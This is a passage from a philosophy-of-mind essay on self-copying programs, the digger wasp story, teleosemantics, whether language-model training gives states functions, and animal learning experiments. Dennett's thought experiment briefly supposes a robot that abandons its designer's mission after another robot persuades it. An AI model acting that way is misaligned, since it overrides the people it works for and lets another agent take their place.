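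The interviewer at Poggio Lab said the book had received outstanding reviews from the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski and others. The reviewer in Open Forum's *Is AI intelligent?* was more guarded, and called intelligence an overheated topic that needs less assertiveness and cooler thinking. Jaeger (2023) had already rejected the kind of continuity the book defends. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* identifies three fundamental differences between living systems and algorithms, and argues that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't become so.

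The soup provides some support for Jaeger's side. A bacterium's genes include instructions for building the machinery that reads and copies genes. The copiers in the soup contain nothing comparable, because the experimenters supply the software that runs their instructions, and no copier can build or repair it.

### The 2026 follow-up

In *BFF* (July 2026), Knierim, Versari and colleagues, including Agüera y Arcas, made the comparison that the first experiment lacked. BFF is their name for the language. Their new detector tests a single program directly. It joins the program to random bytes and runs the pair, then joins the resulting second half to fresh random bytes and runs that pair, continuing for five generations. It repeats this in several separate chains. A program counts as a copier if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reliably survive in the same positions.

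On average, the soup went through about 5 million programs before the first copier appeared. Drawing programs uniformly at random took about 29 million, roughly six times as many. The team then biased the random draws, first by using the byte frequencies that the soup writes shortly before a takeover. They then tried a much simpler rule, in which a coin toss decides whether each byte will be an instruction. In a final version, they also treated the value 64 as an instruction, because bytes in this dialect can set where the heads start, and two heads 64 places apart are lined up to copy one program onto the other.

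Drawing a new program replaces all 64 bytes, whereas an interaction changes only one or two bytes in a hundred until a takeover begins. The team therefore also tested gradual mutation, in which each byte had a small chance of changing at every step. The table gives the average number of programs tested before the first copier appeared.

| Source of new bytes | Whole program drawn afresh | 1 byte in 50 changed per step | 1 byte in 100 changed per step |
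|---|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 29 million | 200 million | 440 million |
| Frequencies written by the soup | 1.7 million | 10 million | 19 million |
| Half instructions | 450,000 | 2.1 million | 4.1 million |
| Half instructions, with 64 counted as one | 94,000 | 520,000 | 990,000 |

Knierim and colleagues conclude that program interaction is not an unusually powerful search method. The table mostly supports them, but gradual mutation is 40 to 90 times slower than the soup if all values are equally likely. It overtakes the soup only when somebody who knows which bytes are instructions adjusts the odds, an adjustment the soup doesn't require. Still, interaction can't contribute anything very sophisticated to the search if a coin toss can replace it.

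The team also tested whether copiers have to be assembled from smaller parts, as the book's account of symbiogenesis implies. They defined a merger as the copying of a run of bytes that the soup had not previously copied together, and they cancelled any interaction whose merger built on too many earlier ones. Copiers could no longer take over, but they still appeared, only somewhat more slowly under the tightest of the ordinary limits. Even when the team forbade all copying, so that programs could only add and subtract, a copier eventually appeared in 40% of very long runs. In the interview with Poggio Lab, Agüera y Arcas conceded that the complexity in the soup is no greater than random selection could produce, but said the important point was that copiers don't need mutation.

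That part of the 2024 result still holds, as does the finding that copiers can take over without a fitness function. Takeover requires interaction, because a program that never interacts with another has nowhere to put its copy, but the first copier can appear by chance alone. This matters for Dennett's claim that generate-and-test operates at every stage. Before the first copier appears, there are many variants but little that preserves the good ones. Good variants are preserved effectively only once a program can copy itself.

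### Whether a copier has a goal

The palindromic program clearly copies itself. To say that it is *for* copying is to claim also that it is supposed to copy, so that a mutated version that no longer copies has failed. Agüera y Arcas's remark about unlucky mutations depends on this further claim. But the mutated program still runs and does something else with its bytes. Calling that a failure assumes that copying was its purpose, which is the point in question. He applies the same test to computers, calling them purposive because they can be broken or buggy, but a computer may have only a derived purpose, one that its makers and users gave it. Something can therefore pass the test without having a goal of its own.

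A copier's history might be a better basis for deciding whether copying is its function. After copiers take over the soup, a typical program is there because its ancestors copied themselves, and on theories that trace purposes to selection, this could make copying its function. The first copier has no such ancestors, and neither do the copiers that Knierim and colleagues drew at random. On these theories, two programs could therefore be identical byte for byte even though copying is the function of only one.

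An interpretationist would ignore the program's history and look only at what it does. Attributing goals to a chess program helps an opponent predict its moves, but saying that the palindrome wants to copy itself doesn't help anyone predict more than saying that it copies itself. It runs the same loop whatever its partner contains, and it has no other method to try if a zero stops the loop. Its instructions do all contribute to one outcome, so it still has a goal in the thinnest sense of the word.

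The population as a whole is more flexible. When zeros disabled the first copier in the traced run, a different family took over, so an observer who expected copying to continue despite the obstacle would have been right. However, no individual program found a way round it. Among Dennett's Darwinian creatures, too, only the population improves, but each creature at least has a fixed response to something in its surroundings.

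The copier doesn't predict anything either, if predicting means modelling one's surroundings and acting accordingly. Its loop depends on having 64 bytes of space next to it, but a key depends on the shape of its lock in the same way without predicting it. Even if an unbroken line of descent connected the first copiers to animals that predict, the ability could have appeared somewhere along the way. Agüera y Arcas would welcome a broader use of words such as "agency", so part of the disagreement is about what the words mean. The broader use makes it harder to arrange minds in stages, because it blurs the difference between a program that only copies and a creature that swims towards warmth.

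The swimming creature, which is on Kokotajlo's lowest level, has to register the temperature and respond in some way other than reproducing. Copying allows such responses to evolve if whatever is copied has room for more than the copying itself. Red dye has no such room, but a copying loop of a few bytes leaves most of a 64-byte program free, and the program's descendants inherit whatever is in the rest. In the soup, some of this extra code protects the program by copying parts of it more than once. Programs in Avida also carry out other computations, but only because the experimenters reward them with running time. The soup offers no such reward and contains little that a program would benefit from detecting.

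## The digger wasp and the vending machine: purposes from evolution and from designers

Most staged accounts put fixed instinct just above mere copying, and philosophers' favourite example of it is a digger wasp. A female *Sphex* digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and stores it underground beside her eggs as fresh food for the grubs when they hatch. Before taking the cricket in, she leaves it at the entrance and goes down, apparently to check the burrow. In the famous story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is below. She drags it back to the entrance and goes down to check again. The experimenter does this forty times, and she never pulls the cricket straight in.

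### From Fabre to Dennett

The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published the observation in 1879. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how it reached philosophers. H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells retold it in *The Science of Life* (1931), and in the same paragraph they reported that an American wasp had behaved differently. The engineer Dean Wooldridge probably took the story from their book for his own 1963 book about the brain. He left out Fabre's name and the American wasp, and compared the routine to a set of computer subroutines. Dennett quoted Wooldridge's version repeatedly from 1973 onwards. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted it in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is really mechanical.

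People with opposite views of the mind found the story useful. Fabre, who rejected evolution, took it to show that insects have only instinct and so differ fundamentally from humans. Wooldridge and Dennett used it to suggest that human intelligence might be a more complicated mechanism of the same kind. Keijzer thinks this is one reason so few people checked it.

### What the wasps did

Fabre's own results were mixed. Every wasp he tested in one colony kept repeating the visit, but wasps in a second colony of the same species started dragging the cricket straight in after a few trials. A third group behaved like the first. He decided the second colony was the exception but didn't explain why.

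The entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested the American wasp on several days, and each time she eventually took her grasshopper in without visiting the burrow first. This took about four repeats on each of the first two days they describe and seven on the last, so there is no sign that she learned from one day to the next. In *Ammophila*, a related genus that hunts caterpillars, the ethologist Gerard Baerends got up to twenty repeats from one species, and Walter Teschner later got no more than three or four from another.

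Jane Brockmann (1985) ran the most systematic trial, on 31 wasps. She moved each wasp's prey to fifteen different places around the entrance, in random order, and finally to the spot where the wasp had left it. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in from one of the new places, five gave up looking for it, and four failed to finish for other reasons. The twelve persistent wasps took the prey in at once when Brockmann put it back where they had left it. Their response therefore depended on where the prey was, which a fixed sequence of movements would not explain.

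The repeated visit may also have a use. Brockmann thought prey could easily get stuck if a wasp pulled it in from the wrong position. Some of Teschner's wasps needed the visit to turn round, because they went into the burrow head first and had to come out head first to grab the caterpillar. To pass the test, they had to learn to turn round above ground.

Other digger wasp behaviour fits the emblem even less well. Baerends found that an *Ammophila* female looks after several nests at once. She inspects each nest in turn, and the number of caterpillars she brings it that day, and even the next, depends on what she found there. One of Teschner's wasps, working on a steep slope, lost her caterpillar six times because it slid away while she was turning round. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle instead, held it above the hole with her legs and got it in.

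So the wasp is a poor example of wholly fixed behaviour. She may still not understand her task, because a rule that weakens with repetition would also get her out of the loop. But she seems to combine an inherited routine, a memory for particular nests and, at least occasionally, something like trying a new method after failures. Dennett's kinds of creature may describe these abilities reasonably well, but they don't classify the whole wasp, because she would belong to more than one kind.

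### Reasons that the wasp does not have

Dennett's main point about such animals still holds despite the correction. If prey gets stuck when a wasp pulls it in from the wrong position, there is a good reason for her to put it back first. She does so because ancestors that did it left more offspring, but she need not have any idea of the reason. Dennett calls this competence without comprehension, and calls such reasons "free-floating rationales". His own example is the cuckoo chick, which hatches in another bird's nest and soon rolls the other eggs out. This gets rid of rivals for food, though the chick surely knows nothing about rivals.

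In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett (2009) finds the same idea in Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. A critic complained in 1868 that Darwin's theory allowed something to make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks the critic described the theory correctly and was wrong only in calling it absurd. Turing later showed that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

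A free-floating rationale explains why a behaviour exists, and it does not depend on the animal's understanding it. The rationale would be the same whether a wasp repeated the visit forty times or stopped after three. The cricket test was supposed to show whether, and how fully, the wasp grasps the rationale, but the actual results were inconclusive.

### Teleosemantics and the frog

If selection can give a behaviour a purpose, it might also give an inner state its content, as teleosemantics claims. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed different versions of this theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, its supporters usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function, because the noise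 didn't help ancestral animals survive.

A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it. It catches flies this way, but it will also swallow a lead pellet tossed at it. Teleosemantics can count the response to the pellet as a mistake, which a simple causal theory can't. The internal state that triggers the snap helped ancestral frogs do better because it led them to flies, so its function is to signal flies. When a pellet triggers the state, the state fails to perform its function, just as a heart does when it stops pumping.

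A state can have this function even if it often gives false alarms. Many animals have brain cells that respond to patterns symmetrical about a vertical axis. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg proposed that this is because, before people put up buildings, almost the only such pattern in nature was another animal seen face on. On this view, the cells signal roughly "someone is looking at you", and an animal benefits from having them even if harmless shapes sometimes startle it.

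The frog example also raises an objection to teleosemantics. The small, dark, moving things in the ponds of the frog's ancestors were mostly flies, and the flies were food, so selection would have gone the same way whether the state was for detecting flies, food or small, dark, moving things. Fodor concluded that functions are too indeterminate to fix content. According to Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, argues that the corresponding state in toads represents small, dark, moving objects. A pellet is such an object, so on her view the state is accurate and the mistake, if there is one, comes later. Millikan instead looks at what must be present for snapping to feed the frog, which makes the content something like "food". Teleosemantics is meant to explain error, but its defenders disagree about whether the frog's visual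 state is mistaken when it responds to a pellet.

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined a more extreme case, in which particles in a swamp come together by chance to form a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. This Swampman talks and acts like the person he duplicates, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so nothing selected his inner states for any purpose. It seems to follow that he has no thoughts, a result that *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls arguably bad. Identical self-copying programs with different ancestries raised the same problem. A defender of the theory can accept this result and say that the theory only needs to fit real animals, not miracles. Anyone who thinks that beliefs depend on what a creature can do now will find this reply hard to accept.

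A further limitation matters more for a staged account of how minds arose, which has to explain how representation began. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains what a state represents only once other parts of the system already use that state in an organised way. The theory can explain why the frog's signal is about flies, but not how a mere chemical reaction first became a signal.

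### The vending machine in Panama

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) accepts much of teleosemantics but rejects the hope that it will reveal exactly what each state means. He starts with an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine goes into an internal state he calls Q. A metal slug of the right size and weight also produces Q, and people naturally call that a mistake. It is a mistake only because the people who built and own the machine want quarters, not because of anything in the machine's physics.

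Someone then ships the machine to Panama without changing anything inside it. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines can't tell the two apart. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder chose the machine for its ability to detect balboas, then accepting its first balboa is a correct detection, and a US quarter now counts as a slug. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although people may soon find a use for the machine.

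Dennett expects his opponents to agree that the machine has only a derived purpose, but to think that human thoughts are different. He asks the reader to imagine wanting to stay alive, in hibernation, until the year 2401. The safest plan is to put the hibernation capsule inside a robot that can find energy and avoid danger. Because its designer will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans, learn from its errors and bargain with rival robots. It may eventually do things its designer would have hated, perhaps because another robot has persuaded it to abandon its mission. If artefacts can have only derived purposes, even this robot has no goals of its own. But Richard Dawkins had described living things as survival machines that natural selection built for the benefit of their genes. On that description people are in the same position as the robot, so if the robot's goals are merely derived,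 human goals are too.

Dennett draws two conclusions that he knows will be unpopular. The first is that people have no special authority about what their own thoughts mean, since their surroundings could change the meaning without their noticing, as happened to Q. The second is that when the evidence supports two accounts of a state's function equally well, no deeper fact makes one of them correct. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) explains that he chose a machine so simple that nobody would look for hidden facts about its errors. He challenges his opponents to say what a more sophisticated system has that would create such facts.

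John Searle answers that minds have original intentionality, that is, their thoughts are about things without getting their meaning from anyone else. On his view, talk of what natural selection "wanted" is only a figure of speech, which can't give a thought its meaning. Dennett agrees that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he thinks this makes it a suitable place for the explanation of meaning to end, as it is in his account of intelligence.

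Fodor tried to explain error without mentioning purposes. Someone may see a cow in bad light and think "horse". According to Fodor, cows can cause that thought only because horses do, whereas horses would still cause it if cows never did. He argues that this asymmetry makes it a thought about horses. Dennett replies that the asymmetry doesn't show that the thought means "horse" instead of "horse or anything that looks very like one", and that to show this, Fodor would have to appeal either to introspection or to the kind of purpose he was trying to avoid.

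Dretske's answer is the most relevant to AI. He agreed that an artefact could come to have original intentionality, but not when it is first made. Engineers build in only an assigned function, and a state gets a function of its own when the system learns to rely on it through repeated experience. Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of learning, so any line between learning what a state means and misapplying it is arbitrary. Dretske accepted that, on his view, the cuckoo chick has no beliefs about eggs because it has learned nothing. Dennett asks why learning should be special, since natural selection also works by trial and error, over many generations.

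I would add that Dennett's comparison has a weakness.

A machine's purpose is what its engineers want from it, and they have that purpose in mind before they build it. Natural selection produced human goals, but it has no intentions and nobody gave us those goals, so they aren't derived in the sense that the vending machine's purpose is. The robot that has abandoned its mission is a better case for Dennett. Its designer's wishes explain how it came to exist, but they no longer explain what it is trying to do. If it has goals at all by then, they aren't derived from the designer's.

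### Whether training is selection

The same question arises for chat assistants. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that their answers can have meaning, and be true or false, because of what their designers intended, which would make the meaning derived. But a language model's inner states develop through training instead of being written by engineers. If training is enough like evolution or learning, those states may have functions that nobody assigned.

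Goldstein and Levinstein argue that it is. Training reduces a numerical measure of a network's errors, called the loss. Arrangements of weights that reduce the loss tend to persist, as traits that improve fitness do, so an arrangement's function is whatever it did to reduce the loss. The main difference they see is that mutations are random and changes to a network's weights are not. They consider this irrelevant because both processes provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

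They are probably right about randomness. The heart gets its function from the reason hearts persisted, and that reason would be the same if the mutations had not been random. A more serious difference is that training usually alters a single network instead of selecting from a population of rivals. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) therefore finds it unclear whether training involves the relevant kind of selection, but notes that on some prominent theories learning is enough by itself. Still, having a goal and a measure of error can't be sufficient for representation. A statistician fitting a straight line to points also adjusts its slope to reduce an error, but the slope doesn't have beliefs about anything.

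The best objection grants that training selects and asks what it selects for. Suppose that, of all the training texts that name the capital of Australia, 60% say Sydney and 40% correctly say Canberra. If the network gives Sydney a probability of q and Canberra the rest, its average loss on that word is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q is 0.6, so training pushes the network towards the more popular wrong answer. The formula doesn't depend on where the Australian government sits. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) makes the general point that this first phase of training favours continuations because they are probable, not because they are true, though they often are. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a theory like Millikan's to the lists of numbers that one algorithm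 uses to encode words, and concludes that these lists describe the contexts in which words appear.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a network could represent the world as a means of predicting the next word. Similarly, evolution favours frogs that leave more offspring, and detecting flies is one means to that end. The parallel is good but incomplete. A frog that snaps at pellets goes hungry, so flies themselves affect which frogs survive, whereas in the first phase of training Canberra can affect the network only through what people have written about it. A state that tracks the city and a state that tracks how people use its name would mostly reduce the loss equally well. The same problem arises with the frog, whose state could track flies or small dark moving things. Selection history alone can't settle which of the two the network's state represents, so we also need evidence about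 its inner states, such as the experiments on Othello-GPT.

Later training changes what counts as success. If human raters mark down "Sydney" because it is false, the network is trained to avoid that answer because of its falsity. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) finds it plausible that such training gives a model functions that involve the world, though it is hard to find any such functions in the earlier phase. An original function can also be replaced. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because children played with it.

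But raters can reward only what they believe to be true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that later training therefore directs a model's representations towards human beliefs rather than the world. This is convincing where the score depends on raters' opinions, but less so where engineers train a model to write programs and score it by running them. A program that crashes gets a low score even if every rater expected it to work. A model trained in both ways might have some states whose function concerns the world and others whose function concerns people's beliefs about the world.

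All these arguments imply that what a model's states represent depends on its past. If a random process produced the same weights as a trained model, the new system would give the same answers, but on a strictly historical theory its states would represent nothing, like Swampman's. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues for an alternative that doesn't rely on functions drawn from causal history. Such an account could treat the two systems alike, but it would need another way to determine when either is wrong.

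## Rats, bees and crows: experiments that separate habit, goal and planning

A rat may press a lever because it knows that pressing brings food and it wants the food. Or the sight of the lever may simply trigger a press, because pressing in that box has brought food many times before. Both explanations fit the rat's past rewards, and both fit its behaviour as long as it wants food. To tell them apart, psychologists changed what the rat wanted and watched whether it kept pressing.

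### Putting rats off their reward

In an outcome devaluation experiment, researchers make a reward unattractive and check whether the animal immediately stops the action that earned it. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another for free. They then used lithium chloride injections, which make rats ill, to give some rats an aversion to the earned food and others an aversion to the free food.

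In the test that followed, pressing the lever produced no food, so the rats could not learn during the test that pressing now led to food they disliked. A rat had a reason to press less only if it combined two things it had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is disgusting. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, reports that rats trained with 100 rewards did press less. An animal that could learn only from the results of its own actions would have kept pressing at first, because pressing had never given it food it disliked.

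In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 rewards with rats that had earned 500, one for every press. The aversion to the food reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second, where rats with the aversion pressed as often as rats without it. Rats in the second group had still learned the aversion, because once the lever delivered food again, they too pressed less than rats without it. The usual conclusion is that pressing starts as a goal-directed action and turns with practice into a habit, which the surroundings trigger regardless of how much the rat values the result.

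The result doesn't contradict the idea that learning from reward evolved before planning, because a species can acquire two abilities in one order while its members use them in another. It agrees with Kokotajlo's example of someone who plans how to brush their teeth and later does it by habit. But the result makes it hard to assign a rat to one stage, since the same rat may press the same lever for different reasons in different weeks.

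### Knowing what an action causes, and wanting it

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned this research into a criterion in 1990 and restated it in reply to critics in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). They hold that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on both a desire for some result and a belief that the action causes it. An action that meets this criterion is goal-directed.

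Devaluation tests whether the action depends on the desire. To test whether the action depends on the belief, experimenters break the link between the action and its result. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a procedure in which an animal that has learned to work for a reward starts to receive the reward whether or not it works. The animal then works less, as expected if it is tracking what its action achieves.

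In a harsher version, the action prevents the reward. Nelson describes a 1998 experiment by Dickinson and colleagues in which rats pressed two levers for pellets. The experimenters then began delivering sugar solution about every 30 seconds, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever pressed that lever less, while rats that had earned 360 on each kept pressing both.

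A pigeon described by Heyes and Dickinson behaved even more oddly. It had learned that a small visual signal predicted food, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. Since food no longer followed the signal, the pecking died out. That brought the food back, so the signal predicted food again and the pigeon resumed pecking. This cycle happened twice in 40 trials. The critics, Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, had suggested that such an animal might still get food often enough to keep believing that its action worked. But the pigeon resumed pecking after getting food by not pecking, the opposite of what that belief would lead it to do.

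The tests can also fail to detect a goal. If rats learn to earn sugar solution while hungry and experimenters then make them thirsty instead, their behaviour changes only if they have previously drunk the solution while thirsty. Without that experience, they may not know what the solution is worth to a thirsty rat, and their unchanged behaviour could be mistaken for habit. Heyes and Dickinson accept that such mistakes are likely and that no single experiment is decisive, so a failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one.

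Allen and Bekoff also objected that beliefs and desires might cause behaviour that isn't a means to anything the animal wants. Heyes and Dickinson agree that this is possible, but ask how anyone could tell such behaviour from behaviour with no belief behind it. They say the same about a bee's inner map. Evolution can make behaviour look rational in an animal's normal surroundings, so we can only find out whether the animal itself is being rational by putting it where the usual rules no longer hold. This seems right as a rule about evidence, but an animal could have beliefs even if nobody has devised a suitable test for them.

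The criterion should interest both interpretationists and representationalists about belief. Anyone taking the intentional stance towards Adams's overtrained rats would have wrongly expected them to stop working for food they disliked, so an interpretationist has a reason not to say that they pressed because they wanted the food. Representationalists can take the rats with less training as evidence for inner states that combine to cause behaviour in the way their theory requires. Even an overtrained rat's pressing has a goal in the thinner sense, because it is organised in a way that normally produces food.

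### How firmly the switch to habit is established

Adams's later experiments showed that repetition alone doesn't produce habits. He had some rats press a lever about 500 times for only 100 rewards. Those trained this way over two days remained sensitive to devaluation, but those trained over ten days did not. In another experiment, rats received a large amount of free food with the levers out of reach before earning a modest number of rewards. They behaved like heavily trained rats, so exposure to the food was part of the explanation.

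The reward schedule matters too. On a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses, so a rat that presses faster eats more. On an interval schedule, a press produces food only after some time has passed, so extra presses gain little. In 1983, Dickinson and two colleagues found that, after the same amount of training, rats on ratio schedules were still goal-directed but rats on interval schedules were insensitive to devaluation. Dickinson suggested that rats pursue a goal only while they experience a strong correlation between how much they press and how much food they get.

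More recent results go against this explanation. Garr, Bushra and colleagues varied the correlation on interval schedules and found that rats remained goal-directed regardless. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that goal-directed control appeared to get stronger as training continued. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla had already reported in 1985 that rats with several actions and rewards to choose from stayed sensitive to devaluation even on the action they had practised most. Extended training can produce habits in rats but often doesn't, and nobody has fully explained when it does.

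Habits are even harder to induce in people in the laboratory. One experiment found that people trained for three days kept pressing a key for food when they were full, whereas those trained for one day cut back. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (Sanne de Wit and colleagues, 2018) reports five failures to induce habits by overtraining, including attempts to replicate that experiment. In *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026), Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues suspected that some apparently habitual participants still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They therefore used money instead, and devalued one outcome by making it cost money. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habit than one, and most students changed their behaviour after the devaluation. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. Like Heyes and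 Dickinson's thirsty rats, these students show how easily a weak devaluation can make a goal-directed action look like a habit.

The evidence that rats have two separate kinds of control is much stronger than the evidence about what makes them switch between the two. In *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003), Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau damaged two neighbouring parts of the rat's frontal cortex. Rats with damage to the first part behaved habitually even after little training, while rats with damage to the second remained goal-directed even after a lot. The same researchers found that temporarily shutting down the second part in overtrained rats made them sensitive to devaluation again. The rats had apparently known all along what pressing produced, but the habit had kept that knowledge from affecting what they did. *Active Inference,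 homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* describes the now common view that reflexes, classical conditioning, habits and goal-directed control continuously cooperate and compete in one animal. Staged accounts can allow for this if later abilities add to earlier ones rather than replace them.

### Learning that one event predicts another

Dennett's tower goes straight from inherited behaviour to learning from reward. Godfrey-Smith thinks this leaves out classical conditioning, so he adds a stage for it. He calls animals that can learn this way Humean creatures, after the philosopher David Hume, who held that when ideas occur together, they come to prompt one another.

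Learning to work a lever needs a stage of its own because it requires an animal to tell good outcomes from bad. An animal without that ability could still learn that a bell comes before food, and start to salivate at the bell. Evolution would have provided the salivating, and experience would have changed only when it happened. If the same animal knocked a lever by accident a few times, it might come to expect food after each knock, but that expectation would give it no reason to knock the lever again.

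The mechanism can be very simple. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to C, which makes the animal salivate. A responds to food and B to the bell, and at first only A's connection is strong enough to make C fire. Each time the bell and the food come together, B and C are active at the same time, which strengthens the connection between them under a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Eventually B can make C fire without any food. This process doesn't involve producing variants and keeping the good ones. Learning from reward requires more, because the animal has to register how its action turned out and let that affect what it does next.

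Godfrey-Smith thinks that this kind of learning probably evolved first, and that a kind resembling natural selection evolved only later. This is the most direct animal evidence against the claim that one mechanism operates at every stage.

The claim that animals at a later stage always have the abilities of the earlier ones has better support. Godfrey-Smith relied on a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng. Researchers had found classical conditioning in most groups of animals with a left and a right side, including a nematode worm with only 302 neurons, and also in a sea anemone. They had found learning from reward in fewer groups, including bees, crabs and crickets, but had not reported it in spiders or wasps. As far as the review showed, every kind of animal that learned from reward was also capable of classical conditioning.

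Godfrey-Smith sees no reason in principle why this must be so. Classical conditioning may be so useful and so easy to evolve that animals never do without it. The pattern therefore supports a tower among animals on Earth, but it gives no reason to expect the same order in every possible mind. The pattern may also be partly an illusion, because researchers may have tested some animals with the wrong stimuli and failed to publish the negative results. It is often unclear which kind of learning an experiment shows. The neuroscientist Björn Brembs points out that an animal that learns to press a lever might be learning that the experience of pressing predicts food, just as it could learn that a bell predicts food.

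Godfrey-Smith wrote in a footnote that he didn't know whether anyone had looked for learning in box jellyfish. In 2023 Jan Bielecki and colleagues reported finding it in *Tripedalia cystophora*, a tiny species that swims among mangrove roots and has no central brain. They put the jellyfish in a tank with pale grey bars on the wall. The jellyfish kept bumping into the wall, apparently because the bars looked to them like distant roots. Within eight minutes they were bumping into it about half as often, which the team described as learning from the consequences of action. The team also trained the jellyfish's sense organs separately by pairing the sight of the bars with a weak electric pulse, which looks much more like classical conditioning.

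If jellyfish can learn in both ways, they fit the nesting, but they make the historical order less certain. Part of the reason for thinking classical conditioning came first was that it was much more widespread, and no animal outside the left-and-right group had been shown to learn from reward. If the jellyfish result holds up, learning from reward evolved either separately in their line or before the two lines split, perhaps 650 or 700 million years ago.

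Learning may be older than animals. In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly offered food on a wire to paramecia, which are single cells, and they later gathered at the wire when it was bare. Critics thought leftover food might explain this. Godfrey-Smith set aside early reports of classical conditioning in paramecia because they seemed to have been discredited. But in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021), Samuel Gershman and colleagues argued that critics had dismissed some of this work too quickly. If Gelber was right, a creature without neurons can get beyond fixed inherited behaviour, though her results wouldn't show which kind of learning evolved first.

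### Abstraction, maps, imitation and causes

Beyond learning from reward, Godfrey-Smith thinks that the tower breaks up. He describes four further abilities and doesn't put them in any order.

Bees are good at abstraction. After learning to choose the larger of two shapes, they also choose the larger of a new pair, even when the smaller one is more like the shape that earned a reward before. So they have learned something about relative size, not just about a particular shape.

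The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats have an inner map of their surroundings, partly because they can take shortcuts they have never practised. Neuroscientists later found "place cells" in the rat's hippocampus, each active when the rat is in a particular spot. In 2023 Chongxi Lai and colleagues trained a computer to read these cells while rats ran through a virtual world. The computer then moved the scene according to the cells' activity instead of the rats' running, and the rats steered themselves to goals by activating the right part of the map. Honeybees get home after disruptions that would defeat simpler methods of navigation, which suggests they have some sort of map too.

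Imitation occurs in animals with little social life, such as red-footed tortoises and stingrays, and more controversially in octopuses. These animals are so distantly related that imitation probably evolved several times. Heyes argues that much of it is ordinary associative learning with another animal as the stimulus. If so, imitators may not need a category of their own.

Copying doesn't necessarily benefit a species either, as a model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers shows. Suppose the right behaviour gives an animal 10 units of benefit and finding it by trial and error uses up 3, so animals that learn for themselves end up with 7. A lone copier among them gets nearly 10, because almost every animal it copies is right. Copiers therefore multiply. But the environment sometimes changes, and the more copiers there are, the more often they copy one another's outdated behaviour. Their average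 falls until it reaches 7, when neither kind has an advantage and the animals are, on average, only as well off as before copying began. This is a problem for any account in which each new stage makes its creatures more successful, though Kokotajlo's imitators should do better than blind copiers because they can also learn for themselves and copy what has worked.

Bees show that learning from others can be valuable without much planning. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box that they could open only in two steps, with no reward for the first. Bees left alone for up to 24 days never worked it out. The team had to train demonstrators by temporarily rewarding the first step, but some untrained bees then learned the whole sequence from a demonstrator without that extra reward. Dennett puts the use of other people's inventions on the top floor of his tower, and these bees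 benefited from a solution that none of them seemed able to find alone.

The remaining ability is one kind of causal reasoning. An animal sees the wind shake a branch and some fruit fall. If it has only classical conditioning, it may learn to expect fruit when the wind blows. If it learns from reward, it may happen to shake a branch one day, get fruit and do it again. Godfrey-Smith calls an animal a Pearlian creature if it realises, from watching the wind, that it could shake the branch itself to get fruit. The name refers to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed a theory of causes based on intervention.

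In 2014 Alex Taylor and colleagues looked for this ability in New Caledonian crows, which make their own tools. They trained crows and two-year-old children on a puzzle box in which certain events led to a reward. Anyone who understood what caused the reward could have worked out that an action they had never tried would also produce it. The children found the new action but the crows didn't, although the crows readily repeated actions that had already earned them food. Ivo Jacobs and colleagues disputed the conclusion in a reply titled "Corvids create novel causal interventions after all" (corvids are the crow family), and Taylor's team answered that the evidence was inconclusive. Failure on one box is weak evidence about a whole species, for the same reason that a failed devaluation test is. But the experiment does show that an animal that is very good with tools can miss something a toddler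 notices.

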